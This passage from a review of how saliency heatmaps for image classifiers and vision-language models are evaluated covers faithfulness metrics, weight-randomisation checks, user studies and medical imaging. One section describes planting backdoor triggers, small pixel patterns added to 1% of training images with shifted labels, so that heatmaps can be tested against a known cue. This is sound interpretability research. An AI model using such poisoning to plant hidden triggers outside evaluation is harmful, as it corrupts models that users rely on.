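F = (sum of all w_ij) / (sum of all |w_ij|)

F is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order. A random map scores about 0, because each pair is equally likely to be in either order.

Suppose a heatmap of the dog photograph has three groups: the head with a score of 1, the wall with 0.1 and the chest with 0. Hiding the head alone lowers the probability by 0.05, hiding the wall alone doesn't change it, and hiding the chest alone lowers it by 0.01.

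| Pair | Difference in score | Right order? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and wall | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Head and chest | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Wall and chest | 0.1 | No | −0.1 |

F is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.9, so the hole over the chest lowers the score only slightly. If the wall scored 0 and the chest 0.2, F would be 1, and it would still be 1 if the chest scored 0.9. SaCo uses the size of the differences only to weight each pair, so it doesn't measure whether the chest is bright enough.

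SaCo also never hides the head and chest together, so it can't show that they are substitutes. A removal test reveals this because it hides regions cumulatively, which Wu and colleagues criticise.

Despite these limits, SaCo gives clear results for some questions. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of making a heatmap from attention on ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers:

| Attention from | Without class gradients | With class gradients |
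|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Adding the gradient of the class score helped more than adding layers. This fits the argument that attention alone lacks class information, although the gradient also measures how strongly the later computation responds to each attention weight.

The scores depend on the number of groups. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.57 with five groups, 0.39 with ten and 0.29 with twenty. Another method, ATTCAT, scored 0.32 with five groups and 0.36 with twenty, so the number of groups changes which method does better. Comparisons between papers that use different numbers of groups are therefore unreliable.

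Wu and colleagues also found that integrated gradients did best on three measures that remove the brightest pixels first and worst on one that removes the darkest first. They treat this disagreement as a defect of the older measures, but it may be partly legitimate, since a map can highlight the most important pixels and still rank the unimportant ones badly.

### Later results with SaCo

Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used SaCo to test a version of TransMM that adjusts the attention maps with features from a sparse autoencoder. TransMM combines attention with class gradients. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, the SaCo score rose by 10.5% to 34.8%, while the score on pixel flipping, a removal test, improved by 1.8% to 10.8%. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the measure.

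SaCo can also be adapted to models that don't classify. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) applies it to a model that estimates a person's pulse from a video of their face, replacing the fall in probability with the change in the predicted pulse wave. The best of four methods scored 0.92. This score isn't comparable with Wu and colleagues' results, which are all much lower, because the model and task are so different.

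A related measure, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the model's output with the sum of the hidden pixels' scores. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that this measure barely distinguished good methods from bad ones. The paper recommends using several measures together.

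### Replacing patches inside the network

Hiding pixels changes everything the network computes from them. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, intervene on the tokens inside a vision transformer instead. Their method, CAAP, makes a heatmap in four steps:

1. Run the network on the photograph and on a blank white image, and save the tokens from every layer.
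2. Start with the blank image's tokens and replace those of one patch and its eight neighbours with the photograph's tokens, in the first two thirds of the layers.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the score of the target class, which becomes the patch's score.
4. Repeat for every patch.

CAAP can compute all the patches together by giving each one its own class token. It inserts tokens rather than removing them because removal underestimates the importance of patches that can substitute for one another. A dog's chest can therefore be bright in a CAAP map even if removing it from the photograph would not change the model's output.

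Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with nine other methods on ImageNet. The faithfulness score in the table is the insertion area minus the removal area, in percentage points. Higher is better in all columns.

| Network | Faithfulness, CAAP | Faithfulness, best other | Pointing game, CAAP | Pointing game, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| CLIP-L | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
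| DINOv2-L | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| DeiT3-L | 33.3 | 35.8 | 82.8 | 70.3 |

CAAP had the best faithfulness score on three of the four networks. These scores come from the removal and insertion tests that the paper criticises, so they don't show whether CAAP handles substitutes better. The pointing-game results have an uncertainty of about four points, which is enough to account for CAAP's lower score on DINOv2.

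Faithfulness depended heavily on the choice of layers and peaked when the researchers replaced tokens up to the middle layers. Tokens in early layers contain little evidence for the class, and those in late layers contain too much information from the rest of the image. Replacing a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst results, while the colour of the blank image hardly affected faithfulness.

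Even in the middle layers, the chest's token contains information from the head. A bright chest in a CAAP map may therefore come from evidence that attention carried there from the head. Covering the head in the photograph before saving the tokens would rule this out. Including each patch's eight neighbours can also fill a hole only one patch wide, as smoothing does. CAAP inserts one small area at a time, so it can miss evidence that has an effect only when several areas are combined, a limitation that Izadi and colleagues acknowledge.

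### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output to the input, and made a new heatmap after each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

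If a heatmap reflects what a model has learned, it should change when the model's weights are replaced with random ones. In tests, heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even when all the weights were random, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, so their crisp outlines came mostly from the image.

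Maps from integrated gradients and input × gradient still showed a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because both methods multiply by the image's pixel values. But the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when signs were included. A person comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

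*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task can distort the result of this test. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The paper still accepts that a heatmap should depend on the model.

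*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises how the test measures similarity. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the criticism is that the image's structure and the scale of the network's activations survive the randomisation, which can keep two maps deceptively similar. The 2026 paper still uses the test but leaves out SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images look.

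Cosine similarity can also mislead. Suppose three patches score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 before the weights are randomised and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 afterwards. The ranking has reversed, but the cosine similarity is 0.98 because all the scores are positive and close together. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that, after randomisation, one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the brightest 10% of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what would be expected by chance. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the map would have seemed not to depend on the weights.

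Researchers still use the test in 2026, though with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and treats the test as a supplementary diagnostic. The paper reports that one of its own methods, SplitLRP, gave almost exactly the same ranking after the last three layers of a network were randomized. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports moderate to large changes for the methods it tested on convolutional networks and vision transformers.

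Sarpong and Commey describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. A method that always darkens the dog's chest could still pass, as long as the rest of its map changed with the weights. Given the later findings, a failure also needs checking with a second similarity measure and with pictures containing more than one object.

The test can detect a class-agnostic map if the tester scrambles only the output layer. Raw attention and rollout don't use the class weights, so their maps don't change. If the tester scrambles the whole network, the attention weights change and both methods may pass.

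Scrambling the network's weights can also help explain why a heatmap splits an object by colour. If the boundary between the desktop and the drawer remains, the colours in the image are enough to produce it, whereas a boundary that disappears depends on something the network learned.

### Planting the evidence

These tests have no known answer to compare the heatmap against, because nobody knows in advance what an ordinary classifier relies on. A tester can supply a known answer by training a classifier to rely on a particular mark, called a trigger, and then checking whether the heatmap highlights it.

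*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) shows how to plant triggers in a network, although it uses them to trace predictions back to training images rather than to test heatmaps. It adds a 3 × 3 pixel pattern to the bottom-right corner of 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each class has its own pattern, and the marked images get the label of the next class. A network trained on these images learns to change its answer when the pattern is present. The tester should confirm this by removing the pattern from a new image and checking that the answer changes back.

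In 2023, Casper and colleagues used planted triggers to test 16 heatmap methods from Captum, a widely used software library. For each image, they measured the average difference between the heatmap and the correct map, which was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They also scored an edge detector and a blank map of zeros.

Most methods usually did better than the edge detector. Only occlusion, a 2013 method that hides one area of the image at a time, consistently did better than the blank map, which highlights nothing. The other 15 methods almost always did worse than the blank map.

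That result is weaker evidence against the heatmaps than it seems, because the measure penalizes faint scores spread over a large area. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of an image. A blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map that gives the trigger a perfect score of 1 and everything else 0.06 has a worse error, 0.057, even though a viewer would spot the trigger at once. But the blank map is also easy to beat, since a map with a single bright pixel on the trigger and zeros elsewhere has a lower error. The share of the heat that falls on the trigger would be a better test of whether the map is useful.

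*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also uses planted evidence, in the form of two-object pictures, and the methods did better on these. The measure may explain the better results as much as the task does, since it requires only a visible contrast between the two objects.

More recent benchmarks extend the idea. *XAI-Units* (2025) evaluates explanation methods with "unit tests", a software engineering term for small checks with a known correct result. For images, the comparison by Nishankar and colleagues lists two benchmarks built on artificial scenes. CLEVR-XAI covers only convolutional networks. FunnyBirds also covers the standard vision transformer, but not newer transformer designs.

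A small trigger in a corner is a poor test for holes and split objects, so the tester has to design the trigger for the failure in question:

- **Class-agnostic maps:** make one heatmap for the trigger's class and another for the class of the original photograph. A conspicuous trigger may attract attention in both, but only the first should show it as positive evidence.
- **Holes:** use a large trigger and train the network so that it needs every part of it. Any hole in the map is then an error.
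- **Colour splits:** use a trigger that is half brown and half black, and give images with only one half a different label. The network then needs both colours, and a map that shows only one of them is wrong.

The main weakness of planted evidence is that the tester chooses something easy to learn and describe. A method that finds a brown and black square may still fail on a real desk, where the evidence is spread over many parts, some of which can replace others.

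### Which check detects which failure

The table assumes the tester looks at results for individual images, not averages. In tests that hide parts of the image, a split object counts as a large hole. These tests can show that the dark drawer matters to the model, but not that colour caused the split.

| Check | Class-agnostic map | Hole | Colour split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, brightest first | Yes, if the picture contains two classes | Yes, even if the dark part has a bright substitute | As a hole |
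| Removal, darkest first | Weakly | If the model needs the dark part | As a hole |
| Insertion | Yes, if the picture contains two classes | If the model needs the dark part | As a hole |
| SaCo | Yes, if the picture contains two classes | If hiding the dark part alone matters | As a hole |
| Scrambling all weights | Not reliably | No | A clue, if the boundary stays |
| Scrambling the output layer only | Yes | No | No |
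| Planted evidence | Yes, with maps for two classes | Yes, if the model needs the whole trigger | Yes, if the model needs both colours |

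## Whether a tidy heatmap means a correct answer

A heatmap can be faithful to the model and still explain a wrong answer. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf because of its ears, a faithful map for "wolf" highlights the husky's ears. The map may be compact, unbroken and entirely on the dog, and a user may take that as a sign that the classifier is right.

### Attention and correctness in vision-language models

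Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, tested this idea on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters each, and PaliGemma, with 3 billion. Their main analysis pooled 3,090 questions: 1,000 from POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, 90 open-ended ones from LLaVA-Bench, and 2,000 of their own about counting and spatial relations.

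For each answer, they averaged the attention that the answer's words paid to each image patch and used two measures of how tidy the result was. Spatial entropy is low when a few patches get most of the attention. The cluster count takes the most-attended patches that together hold 30% of the attention, counts the connected groups they form and subtracts one, so a single group scores zero.

Neither cluster count nor entropy predicted whether the answer was correct. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for cluster count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024).

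Pooling could have hidden a real relationship, because the ideal number of clusters depends on the question. A picture of three baseball players should produce three clusters if the question is how many players there are. But the two measures did no better on POPE alone. The table gives each signal's AUROC on POPE, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

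| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and clusters of attention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The third signal, self-consistency, requires running the model ten times and checking how often it gives the same answer. When all ten answers agreed, 90.8% were correct. The probe is a small classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, and it needs only one run of the model.

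The probe's results are less reliable than they appear. The paper reports identical scores for POPE and LLaVA-Bench for all three models, which is very unlikely given how different the two sets of questions are. On VQA v2 and TextVQA, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and the model's own answer probability did better than the probe in three of six comparisons.

Attention maps contain some information about correctness. A neural network trained on LLaVA's maps from all 32 layers predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.725. But it used 18,432 numbers for each answer, which a person judging the tidiness of one map can't do.

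### Looking at the collar and missing it

In one example from Mann and colleagues, a photograph shows a dog in a red collar on a surfboard. PaliGemma answered "No" to the question "Is the dog wearing a collar?" Its attention formed a single cluster on the dog, with entropy among the lowest 15% in the dataset. The only visible warning was the answer's low probability of 54.6%.

The researchers also converted the model's internal state at each layer into a provisional answer. The probability of "yes" rose over the first ten layers, then fell back by layer 14. The model apparently picked up evidence of the collar but failed to use it.

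Attention weights don't show what a token contains, so the same bright patch on the dog's neck could accompany "yes" or "no". Attention maps also leave out the processing each token goes through separately after attention has moved information between tokens. In LLaVA, at the layer where the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer grew most, this processing contributed 82% of the growth.

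Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Those patches were therefore important for accuracy, but having them available did not guarantee a correct answer.

Scattered attention does not prove that an answer is wrong either. It occurred in 22% of correct answers, often for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

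These results come from raw attention in fairly small models released in 2023 and 2024. Mann and colleagues accept that attention and correctness may be more closely related in larger models. A map that uses the answer's score might also be more closely related to correctness.

Some evidence suggests that a heatmap's position can help indicate whether an answer is correct, even if its tidiness does not. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* examined four algorithms that diagnose colorectal polyps, growths that can develop into cancer. All four were more accurate when more of the heatmap lay on the polyp. A doctor can use this because the polyp is usually visible and the hard part is identifying its type. Position is less useful in the collar example, where the attention was already on the dog.

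A correct answer does not guarantee a sensible map either. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) trained models on artificial collections of items, where they knew which items decided the label. On the simplest task, every model from the best configurations reached 100% validation accuracy. Yet the AUROC for how well attention identified the deciding items differed by as much as 0.74 between training runs of the same configuration. Averaging the attention of 20 models removed most of the bad cases.

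### What people do with heatmaps

Two earlier studies found that heatmaps help people only a little and can make them too trusting. Alqaraawi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), asked 64 participants to predict what a classifier would recognise in new images. Those who had seen heatmaps for similar images were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who had not.

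HIVE (Kim, Meister et al., 2022) tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. Participants tended to believe predictions that came with an explanation, even when the predictions were wrong, and couldn't reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

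*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which bad heatmaps were worse than none. Participants studied five examples of a classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without explanations. One group had seen real explanations with the examples, another had seen none, and a third had seen maps of whatever stands out visually in the image, computed without the classifier. The third group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than the group with no explanations.

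### Medical imaging

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants decided whether each image showed a pathology, such as a fracture, then decided again after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The researchers deliberately used an AI that was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

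| Examinations | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| With a pathology | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Even when the AI was right, seeing its heatmap did not improve accuracy, but seeing its diagnosis did. On examinations with a pathology, accuracy fell after readers saw the heatmap, from 63.3% to 50.7% for students and from 68.4% to 64.5% for qualified radiographers. With the two groups weighted equally, this fall was statistically significant (p = 0.015).

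On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. The drop was reasonable given the AI's record, but the heatmaps may not have caused it, because participants had also seen the AI's diagnoses.

The design has other weaknesses. All participants went through the conditions in the same order, and no group viewed the images a second time without a heatmap. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone.

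*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result, but it also lacks a control group. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. But by the second reading they had already seen the images once, which could explain some of both gains.

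Reviews of the medical literature differ too, probably in part because the studies they cover make different comparisons:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. Most of the 34 compared performance before and after, and in some the clinicians also received the AI's prediction, which could have helped without any explanation.
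- *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers explanations of all kinds. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse than AI without them. Trust and related attitudes rose in four studies, fell in three and stayed the same in three.

A fall in trust can be a good result. In two studies in the second review, explanations lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong.

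Clinicians are often unconvinced by heatmaps. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, specialists in reading X-rays disagreed with the heatmaps 45.8% of the time and fully agreed 22.2% of the time. The 26 medical experts in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* found Grad-CAM and LIME reasonably understandable but were neutral on whether the maps improved their trust. A surgeon in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* objected that a saliency map shows where the AI is looking but not how confident it is.

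### Changing the map itself

Few experiments have changed how class-specific or dense the maps are. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues' *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) did so for models that score how well an image matches a description. These models represent words such as "dog" and "sheep" similarly, so a heatmap for "sheep" may highlight a dog when there is no sheep. The paper proposes removing the part of a word's representation that it shares with related words, much as CASE does with gradients.

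The researchers showed 200 participants heatmaps made with and without the fix, from images containing at least two objects. Participants chose which of two objects the model was focusing on, or "none of them". They were more accurate and more confident with the fix, and after learning the right answer, they rated the heatmaps made with it higher. The published statistics imply that the fix explained about 7% of the variation in accuracy that remained after accounting for the heatmap method.

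This is good evidence that class-specific maps help people see which class a map explains. But the fix also made the maps match the objects' outlines slightly better, so class-specificity may not account for the whole effect. Participants did not judge whether the model's answer was correct.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, come closest to testing density. They made gradient heatmaps from three networks: one trained normally, one trained to resist small changes designed to fool it, and one trained like the second, with an added smoothing step. The first network's maps were noisy, the second's were sparser, and the third's were sparse but more coherent. They asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate from 1 to 5 how much the map made them trust the classification.

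| Network | Average trust | Accuracy on clothing images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Resistant | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Resistant, with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

Participants least trusted the network that was right most often. Their ratings were partly justified, since the other two networks did far better on images altered to fool them, but participants judged by the maps alone. Some praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

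*MorphoSHAP* (2026) controlled for coverage instead of varying it, so no competing method could gain an advantage by revealing more of the picture. Its 43 participants had to name an object from a heatmap and a masked image.

None of these experiments measured whether a denser or more class-specific map helps people tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Finding a background cue

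Heatmaps have a stronger record when users want to know what a model relies on. In the paper that introduced LIME, *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

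The maps worked here because snow is easy to see and clearly not part of a wolf. The students also only had to notice a pattern across several images, which is easier than deciding whether one answer is right. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations were much less useful when people did not know what cue to look for, especially if it was something like a slight blur in the background.
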